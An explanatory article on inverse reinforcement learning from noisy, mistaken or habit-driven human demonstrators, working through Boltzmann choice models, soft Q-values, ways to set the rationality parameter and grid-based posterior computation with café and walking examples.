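# Inverse reinforcement learning from noisy, uninformed human demonstrators

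## Inferring what someone wants from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person, an animal or a machine wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to how desirable each action is in each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead infers the reward function from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known early use in which engineers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight from recordings, then used the result to train a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of,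 which used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer and improved route quality by 16–24%. Economists developed closely related methods independently, called dynamic discrete choice.

Most IRL methods assume that the person being observed acts optimally given how the task really works, apart from some noise in their decisions (*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, 2025). Pilots may come close to this, but most people usually don't.

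A woman walks past an open café every lunchtime on the way back to her office. She may dislike the place, think it is closed, love the cakes but be avoiding them on purpose, or simply be choosing carelessly. She is the demonstrator, whose behaviour supplies the evidence, and the person or program that infers what she wants from it is the observer. The observer sees the same walk in every case, but a helpful friend would tell her the opening hours if she thought the café was closed and wouldn't mention it if she was avoiding the cakes.

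### The walk as a decision problem

To calculate anything, the observer needs a formal description of her situation, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

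The three relevant states are the street corner, a café table and the office canteen. At the corner she can turn into the café or walk on. If she turns in, she gets a table three times in four; otherwise the café is full and she eats in the canteen. Walking on always leads to the canteen. Suppose her reward is 10 for a café lunch, 5 for a canteen lunch and −2 for queuing at the café door, γ is 0.8, and the episode ends with lunch.

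A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward she can expect if she takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. She has nothing left to decide once she leaves the corner, so the sums are short:

Q(turn in) = −2 + 0.8 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 5) = 5

Q(walk on) = 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4

In longer problems the worth of the next state depends on choices still to come. If she will make those choices perfectly, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which T is the transition model, s′ the next state and a′ the next action:

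Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′)

The sum is over possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in each of those states. The asterisk marks the Q-value under the best possible policy.

### Turning the problem round

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the original inverse problem of extracting an MDP's reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Two of their three algorithms assume the demonstrator's entire policy is known. The third uses a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is what an observer normally has. They also recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including, as Arora and Doshi note, one that is zero everywhere.

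An earlier formulation by Stuart Russell, from 1998, called for measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what its senses take in, and a model of the environment. The translation into an MDP dropped only the sensory measurements. This loses nothing if the demonstrator sees everything that matters, but it leaves out what explains the behaviour of a woman who has misread the sign on a café door.

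Strict optimality also fails on contact with data. In the example, turning in is better by 1, so a perfect planner turns in every day, and a single walk past the door would rule out these rewards altogether. Observers therefore soften the assumption. The Boltzmann choice rule makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

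where the sum runs over all the actions b that are available in s. The rationality parameter β says how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. With two actions only the difference between the Q-values counts. The woman's advantage of 1 for turning in gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, at β = 1, and 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%, at β = 2. Where β comes from, and whether one number can do this job, depends on why the choices vary in the first place; economists, for instance, put the variation down to things that the demonstrator can see and the observer cannot.

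Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this rule to treat actions as evidence. The observer starts with a prior, the probability of each candidate reward function before any data. The Boltzmann rule supplies the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if that reward function were the true one. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability afterwards:

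P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) P(R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a series of choices, the likelihood is a product with one factor per choice. This step relies on Ramachandran and Amir's explicit assumption that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy throughout. They also assume that she is trying to maximise her reward and is not, say, exploring.

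The answer is now a probability distribution over reward functions, and it can still guide action. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss over the posterior is the best policy for the average reward function. They tested the method on flawed simulated demonstrators. One had learned its task by trial and error and stopped short of the optimum, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's in random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. However, the flaws were mild, because the learner had come reasonably close to the best policy and the planner looked almost as far ahead as the full horizon.

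### Four departures from the ideal expert

The café example shows the effect of a more serious flaw. Suppose she walks past the café five days in a row and the observer sets β = 1. The table compares three explanations with equal prior probability. If a café lunch is worth only 5 to her, the same as the canteen, the Q-value of stopping there drops from 5 to 2. If she loves the café but believes it is shut, she expects to queue for nothing and eat in the canteen anyway, so the Q-value is also 2.

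| Explanation | Q(turn in) | Q(walk on) | Chance of walking on | Posterior after five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café lunch worth 10, knows it is open | 5 | 4 | 27% | 0.1% |
| Café lunch worth 5, knows it is open | 2 | 4 | 88% | 49.9% |
| Café lunch worth 10, believes it is shut | 2 | 4 | 88% | 49.9% |

An observer who assumes she knows the café is open ends the week 99.7% sure that it is worth no more to her than the canteen. If the observer instead allows that she may wrongly think it is closed, the probability that she would love to eat there is still about one half. The data are the same in both cases, and the conclusions differ because of the behavioural model, which is the observer's assumption about how reward, beliefs and errors together produce behaviour.

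Wrong beliefs need their own term. The demonstrator computes her Q-values from a subjective model, which is the transition model or belief she acts on, so the observer has to use the same model to compute them. Wrong beliefs cause systematic mistakes, so more data of the same kind will not average them out and may only make the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

Random errors, by contrast, are equally likely on any day, so over many days the better action is still chosen more often. With two actions, the Boltzmann rule gives the worse one a probability below one half at every β above zero. Carelessness can therefore explain an occasional lapse but is unlikely to explain a daily habit. Even a woman who tossed a coin at the corner would walk past five times in a row in only one week out of 32, on average. A low β weakens the preference that the observer infers but can't reverse it.

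Her plans may also change with time. At breakfast she may prefer the canteen to the café, but prefer the café once she reaches the corner and the cakes are a minute away. Her beliefs are accurate and her tastes haven't changed, but she gives more weight to a pleasure that is now close. If she foresees this, she may take a longer street to avoid the corner. The standard likelihood uses one Q-value for each action in each state, regardless of how far off the reward was when she made the plan, so it can account for the detour only as a mistake or a fondness for walking.

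The product formula fails when the demonstrator is still learning what she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe a film-service user who tries many genres before finding out that she likes thrillers best. They point out that the Boltzmann rule describes a failure to optimise and does not in itself model learning, and that earlier work on flawed demonstrators had mostly kept the policy fixed over time. Suppose a newcomer to the office eats at the café once in her first ten lunches and nine times in the next ten. A Boltzmann observer who pools all twenty lunches concludes that she is indifferent, because she ate at the café for half of them. The last ten lunches alone imply, at β = 1, a Q-value advantage of about 2.2 for the café. An observer who models the learning can give the later choices more weight.

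Human behaviour is imperfect in other ways besides these four. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, add limited foresight. Standard IRL assumes that the demonstrator sums rewards over the whole future, whereas their model lets the planning depth depend on the state. In a simulated road-crossing task with 52 participants, the share of held-out actions predicted correctly rose from 55% to 65%, and in a driving task with 47 participants it rose from 63% to 72%. However, the learned reward function was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the better predictions did not reveal anything new about what the participants wanted.

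The natural response is to include the extra unknowns in the likelihood and infer them along with the reward. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for the noise level, the demonstrator's beliefs, how steeply she discounts delayed rewards, and whether she foresees her own changes of mind. Each candidate explanation specifies a reward and a value for every other unknown, and the observer sums the posterior over everything except the reward to infer what the demonstrator probably wants. However, each added unknown gives the observer another way to attribute a choice to something other than the reward.

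Some researchers avoid modelling the errors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) object that fitting by likelihood tends to assign high reward to whatever people do often, even when it serves them badly. Their method needs only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and it keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. This avoids relying on a wrong explanation of why people err. But someone has to supply the limits, and a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward function.

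### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

Imitation learning uses demonstrations without inferring rewards. It fits a rule from states to actions directly, as one might train a program to label photographs, and it doesn't require assuming that the actions were good. If the demonstrator is excellent and the task won't change, copying their behaviour may be enough.

The usual argument against copying behaviour directly is that circumstances change. Arora and Doshi observe that even a slight shift in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still applies and can be used to compute a new policy. Economists rely on the same property. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust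 report that a team led by Gillingham estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what they would choose under different taxes. By these calculations, lower taxes on cars together with higher taxes on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

A second argument against imitating flawed demonstrators is that the copy repeats their mistakes, even if the world stays the same. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program that imitates this person well will keep smoking. Standard IRL does little better. The Boltzmann rule never favours the worse action, so an observer who uses it and assumes that the smoker has accurate beliefs and fixed tastes must conclude that smoking has the higher Q-value. An assistant acting on that conclusion would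 keep supplying cigarettes. Tests of predictive accuracy would not expose the error, because the observer's model would still predict the smoker's behaviour very well.

People can disagree about which of the smoker's wishes should count. An economist who defines preference by choice would say that the smoker prefers to smoke, because they buy cigarettes every day. Evans and colleagues instead define what a person values as the utilities before any discounting for delay. The data cannot show which definition is right. A separate term for temptation lets the observer consider a reward function in which not smoking is worth more, and still predict that the smoker will have a cigarette tomorrow.

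## Choosing a model of random error

The Boltzmann rule gives each action a probability but doesn't explain why the demonstrator sometimes takes a worse one. At β = 1, the woman at the corner who likes the café and knows it is open goes in on 73% of days. On the other 27%, she may have missed the door by mistake because she was on the phone, or she may have had a reason the observer couldn't see, such as a colleague waiting in the canteen.

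### Slips and hidden reasons

Economists usually attribute the apparent randomness in a demonstrator's choices to rewards that the observer can't see. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, each action a carries an extra reward ε(a) that the demonstrator knows when she chooses but the observer doesn't. She makes no mistakes, because she always picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a).

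Suppose these extra rewards are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random values, and let σ be its scale. The probability that action a comes out on top is then

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

which is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/σ. The café shows why. The woman turns in unless the extra reward for walking on beats the extra reward for turning in by more than 1, her Q-value advantage. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, so it stays below 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ)). At σ = 1 that is 73%, as before. Daniel McFadden developed the model for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. The Gumbel shape is mainly a convenience: as Rawat and Rust note, normally distributed shocks give no such formula and need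 far more computation.

Slips and hidden reasons predict the same choices at the corner, but they disagree about how well off she is. With Gumbel shocks, the average value of her best option, extra reward included, is

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

At σ = 1 this comes to log(e⁵ + e⁴), or 5.31. That is more than the 5 she would get by always turning in, because on some days she has a good reason to walk on and does. If she walks on only by mistake, the corner is worth 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × 4 = 4.73. The difference between 5.31 and 4.73 is 0.58, which is the entropy of her choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Rawat and Rust show that σ times this entropy equals the hidden reward she collects on average. An assistant who steered her into the café every day would therefore raise her average from 4.73 to 5 if she had been walking on by mistake, but lower it from 5.31 to 5 if she had been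 walking on for good reasons.

A middle position is that finding out how good each option is takes effort or attention. Matějka and McKay, whom Rawat and Rust cite, derived the same formula under this assumption in 2015, with entropy representing that effort or attention. However, their model covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence means tracking what the person has found out so far.

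### Hard and soft Q-values

When the demonstrator makes a sequence of decisions, the cause of the randomness also affects the likelihood, because the Q-value of an early action depends on what the demonstrator expects to do later. Ramachandran and Amir put the optimal Q-values into the Boltzmann rule, so their demonstrator chooses noisily now but plans as if every later choice will be optimal. Rawat and Rust describe this as treating random choice as optimisation error.

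The alternative is to let her anticipate the later randomness. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the equations for β = 1. With β written in, they are

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, a))

A "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the hard maximum over next actions in the Bellman equation, which is otherwise unchanged. The soft maximum approaches the hard one as β grows. At a moderate β, the soft value is higher wherever several good actions are available, because the demonstrator may turn out to have a hidden reason to prefer any of them.

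Machine-learning researchers reached these equations without assuming hidden rewards. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed that the observer look at features of the behaviour, such as the length of a route or its number of turnings. Many patterns of behaviour have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations, and the observer picks the one with the highest entropy because it assumes the least beyond the data. The 2008 method measured the entropy of whole trajectories. According to Rawat and Rust, this counted luck in the environment as well as variation in the choices, which produced a bias towards risk wherever outcomes were uncertain. In 2010 Ziebart and others replaced this method with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the variation in the demonstrator's choices.

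The solution is the Boltzmann rule with soft Q-values and a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. To find the weights, the observer repeats three steps:

1. Work backwards through the problem to get the soft Q-values for the current weights.
2. Run the resulting policy forwards to get its expected feature totals.
3. Raise the weight of each feature that the demonstrator collected more of than the policy does, and lower the others.

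The process stops when the totals match. Rawat and Rust call the result nearly identical to the economists' model with Gumbel shocks. They also report that Ziebart's method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

Hard Q-values can favour paths with few branches. Suppose the woman can go back to the office by road or through a park, where she can take either the pond path or the tree path. All three routes are equally good, and she doesn't discount. With hard Q-values, the road and the park gate tie, so she takes the road 50% of the time and each park path 25%. With soft Q-values at β = 1, the gate is worth log 2 (about 0.69) more than the road because it leads to two options, so she takes each route a third of the time.

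This changes what the observer infers. If she takes the three routes equally often, an observer using hard Q-values has to conclude that she likes the park more than the road, by 0.69, whereas one using soft Q-values concludes that she likes all three the same.

Rawat and Rust present this "label bias" as a defect of the Bayesian method that maximum causal entropy removes. That is fair if the walker compares whole routes, but a walker who chooses with random error at each fork would produce the 50–25–25 split. Soft Q-values have a different problem, because they give each path its own independent shock even when the paths are nearly identical. If the two park paths only pass on either side of a flower bed, the walker would hardly think of them as separate options, yet drawing both on the map raises the predicted share of walks through the park from a half to two thirds.

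### Four ways to set β

The simplest choice is one fixed β, often 1. If β is too high, the observer overreacts to lapses. Suppose going into the café is better by 1 than walking past it. Walking past then has a probability of 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5, so the observer could nearly rule out the true reward function after a single distracted lunchtime.

The observer can instead fit β together with the reward. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this for a robot arm carrying a cup to a table. The robot's reward model uses three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Doubling the reward and halving β predicts the same behaviour, so the paper fixes the overall scale of the reward weights to make values of β comparable.

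They then compared three demonstrations. For a perfect simulated one, which kept the cup close to the table, the posterior put high probability on the correct weights and the highest β. A real person's less tidy demonstration of the same movement still led to the correct weights, but with a lower β. The third demonstration was also perfect, but it aimed to keep the cup away from a person's body, and the robot had no feature for that distance. The posterior then spread out over all the reward weights at the lowest values of β. This is sensible because at β = 0 every reward function gives the data the same probability, so the robot learns nothing from a demonstration it can't explain.

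People are more reliable in some situations than in others, so β can also vary. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes β a function of the state, but points out that with only one demonstrator we can't distinguish the effects of this function from those of the reward. Lerner therefore assumes several demonstrators who share one reward function and differ in skill.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one judgement to the next. Their subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is the two-action Boltzmann rule, applied to the difference between the answers' rewards. A second language model acts as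 a judge and estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D)))

where c is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. A suspicious choice gets a β near 0 and a sound one a β near 1. D depends on the answer the person chose, so a good answer to a misleading question keeps its full weight.

The main test used about 29,000 multiple-choice cases designed to provoke biases. Horter and colleagues simulated the human judgements, making the biased answer win three times as often as the correct one. A language model trained on these comparisons with varying β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, against 42.4% before training. Accuracy fell to about 2% when β was fixed (at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1) or random. On a smaller dataset with 21 test questions, accuracy was 49.2% with varying β and about 10% with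 the alternatives.

It makes sense that no fixed β helped, because a β shared by all votes doesn't affect which answer gets the higher reward. When a pair of answers has three biased votes and one correct vote, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if the β on its vote is more than three times the β on each biased vote. The judge supplied the information about which votes to trust, and the results depended on how often it detected the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected over 85% of the time, and by at most one point on the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. The researchers also tuned k and c using the questions' known correct answers, which don't exist for something like a person's taste in lunches.

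The fourth option gives each feature of the task its own β. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee and concentrates so hard on keeping the cup upright that its distance from a laptop varies by accident. In their model the probability of a demonstration τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i over the demonstration, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably they attended to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the behaviour, so a neglected feature looks exactly like an unimportant one.

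To find features that demonstrators may have ignored, Merker and colleagues measure how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People keep a feature fairly constant when they are controlling it, so the robot compares the observed variance with simulated variances for attended and ignored features. It then names the features that seem to have been ignored and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. The original demonstrations get a low β for those features and a high β for the rest, and the new ones get the reverse.

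In simulations with ten initial demonstrations, this method recovered the reward better than asking about features at random. The researchers then told twelve people which feature the robot was unsure about before they guided a real robot arm. Adding their demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale when each feature had its own β, but worsened it by 0.017 when every feature had the same β. The effect is small, and the researchers always named the right feature, which a robot working alone might not always identify.

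### Errors that repeat

All four options still treat each choice as an independent draw once β is set, which rules out habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the shortest, and the observer knows that the person wants a short walk, but the person takes A four days in a row. The Boltzmann rule gives B the same probability on the fifth day as on the first, because once the reward is known, the probability of an action depends only on the current state. Real people repeat themselves out of habit, muscle memory or a fixed misunderstanding. Rawat and Rust call independent shocks a restrictive assumption that economists make largely to keep the computation manageable.

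Laidlaw and Dragan's reply, now four years old, is to apply the exponential rule to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the total reward expected from following policy π. The person draws a policy once and sticks to it, so each action is evidence about the next. Suppose the woman at the corner has one of three policies, J is her expected Q-value for one lunch, and β = 1. The table shows what happens when she walks past the café five days in a row, although the observer knows that she likes it and that it is open.

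| Chance of walking on each day | J | Probability before | Probability after five walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.95 | 49% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 4.50 | 31% | 6% |
| 95% | 4.05 | 20% | 94% |

The predicted chance that she walks on starts at 37% and ends at 92%. Under the ordinary Boltzmann rule it stays at 27% throughout.

A habit also weakens the evidence about her tastes. If a café lunch were worth 5 to her instead of 10, the Q-value of turning in would be 2 instead of 5, and her chance of walking on would be 88% instead of 27%. With independent noise, five walks past favour 5 over 10 by about 377 to 1. If she draws one of these three policies and keeps to it, the same five walks favour 5 over 10 by only about 3 to 1, because the last four only repeat the first.

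Real tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate policies that were varied and reasonably successful. They tested it on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The network was trained without any human play and predicted each action from the player's earlier actions in the same game of about three minutes. In all three kitchens tested, it predicted almost as well as an imitation model trained on separate human games, while the ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing.

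Part of that gap came from players standing still, which made up most of the recorded actions. When the researchers excluded these actions, the Boltzmann model improved but remained worse than the other two. The researchers gave both their own model and the Boltzmann model the true reward function and left inferring unknown rewards to future work. The experiment therefore shows that their model predicts behaviour better, but only suggests that it would recover preferences better. The method also assumes that people are usually close to optimal, so it treats a habit that loses a lot of reward as improbable before observing any behaviour.

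### When the noise term hides a mistake

A low fitted β is one warning. It may mean that the person is careless, but the perfect demonstration with the missing feature also gave a low β. Bobu and colleagues suggest that if the most probable β is below a set threshold for every candidate reward, the robot should stop and ask.

Errors that cluster in the same states are stronger evidence against independent random error. Suppose a walker passes the same ten corners every day for ten days, and always takes the better turning at nine of them and the worse turning at the tenth. If every corner matters equally, a single β fitted to these hundred choices gives a 10% chance of error at each corner. The probability of ten independent errors in ten visits to the same corner is then one in ten billion. In the *Overcooked* recordings, players also returned to a state and repeated the same poor action,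 while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different one.

Vague predictions are a related sign. The fitted model assigns 90% probability to one turn and 10% to the other at all ten corners, although the walker always turns the same way at any given corner. Breaking the predictions down by state shows that they are too cautious at nine corners and badly wrong at one. In the overall fit, these errors could look like ordinary human noise.

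These checks work only when no candidate reward function can explain the mistaken behaviour. Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer set of candidates makes a false explanation easier to find, and that it may take many more demonstrations before every candidate fails. The checks miss the mistake of the woman who wrongly thinks the café is shut. An observer who attributes her daily walks to a low value for a café lunch will find a high β, confident predictions and no clustered errors, but will have inferred the wrong reward.

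## Computing the answer on a grid of parameter values

Once the observer has chosen a behavioural model, computing the posterior can still take a lot of arithmetic. The total in Bayes' rule is hard to calculate because rewards and β can take any value in a range, so it covers infinitely many candidates. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that only a few special cases have an exact solution. Researchers therefore approximate the posterior or, according to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), settle for the single reward function that fits the data best.

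The simplest approximation is a parameter grid, which replaces the range with a finite list of values and turns the total into an ordinary sum. Sometimes the list includes every possible value. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), for example, a robot watches someone move around a small map with only eight possible reward functions, and it starts by giving each a probability of 1/8. More often, the list approximates a continuous range, and the answer depends on how well the observer chose the values.

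### The algorithm

1. Choose the unknown parameters, with a range and a spacing for each.
2. List every combination of their values. Each combination is a grid point and fully describes one possible demonstrator.
3. Give each grid point a prior probability.
4. Solve the planning problem at each grid point to get that demonstrator's Q-values.
5. Work out the log-probability of every observed action from the Q-values, and add these to the log of the prior.
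6. Normalise, so that the probabilities of all the grid points add up to 1.
7. Sum over the parameters that are not of interest.

In pseudocode:

```
for each grid point (rewards, β, other unknowns):
    Q = plan(rewards, other unknowns)
    score = log(prior)
    for each observed state s and action a:
        score += β·Q[s,a] − logsumexp(β·Q[s,b] for every action b)

total = logsumexp(all scores)
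posterior of a grid point = exp(its score − total)
posterior of a parameter value = sum over the grid points that have it

logsumexp(x):  m = max(x);  return m + log(sum(exp(x − m)))
```

The code adds logarithms because a product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic goes down to about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. *BDA lecture 4*, a set of slides from Aki Vehtari's Bayesian data analysis course, gives the example of 600 random draws from a normal distribution. Multiplying their densities gives exactly 0, while adding the logarithms gives −847.3. If every grid point scored 0, the observer could not normalise the scores.

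Normalising requires exponentials again, which could bring the problem back. The log-sum-exp step prevents this by subtracting the largest score, m, before exponentiating. The best grid point then contributes exp(0) = 1, and any point that still rounds to 0 is too improbable to matter. The step also prevents numbers from becoming too large. If a computer takes the exponentials first, it evaluates log(e⁸⁰⁰ + e⁸⁰⁰) as infinity, but the correct answer is 800.69.

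### Eight visits out of ten

A man chooses between café A and café B on ten visits and picks B on eight of them. The observer wants to know u = R(B) − R(A), the extra reward he gets from B, and doesn't know his β either. Letting u be −1, 0, 1 or 2 and β be 0.5, 1 or 2 gives 12 grid points, each with a prior probability of 1/12. Each visit involves a single choice, so there is nothing to plan, and the Boltzmann rule becomes

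P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βu))

At u = 1 and β = 1, P(B) is 0.731, so the log-likelihood is 8 log 0.731 + 2 log 0.269 = −5.13. At u = 0 he chooses at random whatever β is, which gives 10 log 0.5 = −6.93. The prior is the same everywhere and drops out. The highest log-likelihood on the grid is −5.13, and two points share it. After the subtraction those two count as 1 each, the three points with u = 0 count as exp(−1.80) = 0.165 each, and all twelve add up to 4.86. Dividing by 4.86 gives the posterior:

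| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | Total for u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −1 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.01 |
| u = 0 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.10 |
| u = 1 | 0.112 | 0.206 | 0.179 | 0.50 |
| u = 2 | 0.206 | 0.179 | 0.010 | 0.39 |
| Total for β | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 1 |

The right-hand column gives the posterior for u after summing over β. The probability that he prefers B is 0.89. Averaging P(B) over all twelve points, weighted by their posterior probabilities, gives a 75% chance that he picks B next time. This is a little below the 80% of the time he has picked B so far, because the posterior still gives some weight to indifference.

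### Strong tastes or steady choices

The points (u = 2, β = 0.5) and (u = 1, β = 1) tie at 0.206 because only the product βu enters the formula, and it equals 1 at both. A careless man with a strong preference for B behaves exactly like a more careful man with a milder one. More visits can't break the tie. If he picks B on 80 visits out of 100, the observer can be almost certain that he prefers it, but u = 1 and u = 2 still have a probability of 0.50 each.

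*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) compares a grid over reward weights and β with a search for the single most probable combination. In the café example, such a search would return one of the two tied points, possibly depending on where it started, and would not reveal the other.

Fixing β in advance hides how much the answer depends on it. An observer who sets β = 0.5 uses only the first column of the table and finds u = 2 most probable, at 58%. One who sets β = 2 finds u = 1 most probable, at 80%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that a robot becomes more confident as the β it assumes rises, and finds that setting β too high damages the inference more than setting it too low. Although that result is about a single fixed β, it is also a reason to include low values in a grid.

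A reward of known size would separate the tied points. Suppose B sometimes has a queue, and the observer knows that waiting lowers the man's reward by 1 unit. On those days the difference in reward between the cafés is u − 1, so he should pick B 62% of the time if (u = 2, β = 0.5) and 50% of the time if (u = 1, β = 1). Without a known reward, the observer can fix the scale of the rewards by convention, as Bobu and colleagues did for their robot arm, and report only how the rewards compare. With just two cafés, the observer can then report only which one the man prefers.

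### When actions come in sequence

Planning matters when one choice leads to another. Suppose the man stands at a corner, where he can eat at A or turn into a side street. In the side street he can eat at B or walk on to a sandwich shop. A and the sandwich shop both have a reward of 0, B has a reward of u, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Value iteration is a standard way to solve such a problem. It sets every state's value to 0, then repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all states until the values stop changing. At u = 2, the first sweep gives the side street a value of 2, and the second gives turning off at the corner a value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If β = 1, he has an 86% chance of turning off and then an 88% chance of picking B, so the whole trip to B has a 76% chance.

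At u = −1, his best plan in the side street is to walk past B to the sandwich shop. Turning off is worth 0, the same as eating at A, so he turns off half the time. He then stops at B by mistake 27% of the time, so the same trip now has a probability of 0.13. The observer can't get this figure by adjusting the calculation for u = 2, because the man is now heading for a different place. The observer has to solve the planning problem again for each new set of rewards and each new belief about which streets are open.

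Hard Q-values don't depend on β, so the observer can plan once for each set of rewards and reuse the result for every β on the grid. Soft Q-values do depend on β, so the observer must plan again for each β. In both cases, β and reward scale still trade off against each other, however long the sequence.

Processing new observations takes comparatively little computation. As long as the demonstrator's policy stays fixed, the observer can store the Q-values and the score at each grid point, then add one log-probability to each score for every new action. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* updates the posterior after each sequence of actions, and suggests updating it after every action when there are few sequences.

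### Choosing the range and the spacing

If the café grid had stopped at u = 1, that value would have had 82% of the posterior, and the observer would have reported a mild preference with some confidence. Probability piling up at the end of a range is a sign that the range is too narrow. An analyst can check the total probability at the lowest and highest values of each parameter and, if either is far from zero, widen the range and rerun the calculation.

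The grid in the table fails this check, because its highest value, u = 2, has 39% of the posterior. Extending u to 6 in steps of 1 cuts the probability of u = 2 to 24% and puts 39% on the values above it. The probability that the man prefers B rises only from 89% to 93%, so that conclusion is safe. But the estimate of how strongly he prefers it depended on where the grid stopped.

Widening the grid doesn't always help, because a lower β can always make up for a larger u. If the grid included β = 0.1, u would have to go up to about 40 before its probability became small. In that case the data can't determine the reward scale, so the observer needs to fix it by convention or choose a prior that makes extreme rewards less likely.

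The range also acts as a prior. The café grid has two positive values of u and one negative value, so it made a preference for B twice as probable as a preference for A before the man had visited either café. A range centred on 0 avoids this.

When a parameter has no natural upper limit, plotting the prior and the likelihood before building the grid helps. *Chapter 6 Approximating the Posterior*, from the statistics textbook Bayes Rules!, does this for the average number of events in an hour. The plot shows that values above 15 are implausible, so the grid runs from 0 to 15 with 501 points. A different prior may need a different range. *Bayesian Data Analysis, 3rd ed*, a worked exercise on notebook.community that uses a 100-by-100 grid, tells students to recheck the range and spacing when they change the prior.

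A grid that covers the right range can still be too coarse. The textbook also estimates a success rate from nine successes in ten attempts, first using six grid values from 0 to 1, spaced 0.2 apart. This grid puts 99% of the posterior on 0.6 and 0.8 and essentially nothing above 0.8, although the exact posterior gives about a 50% chance that the rate is above 0.8. A grid of 101 values closely matches the exact posterior.

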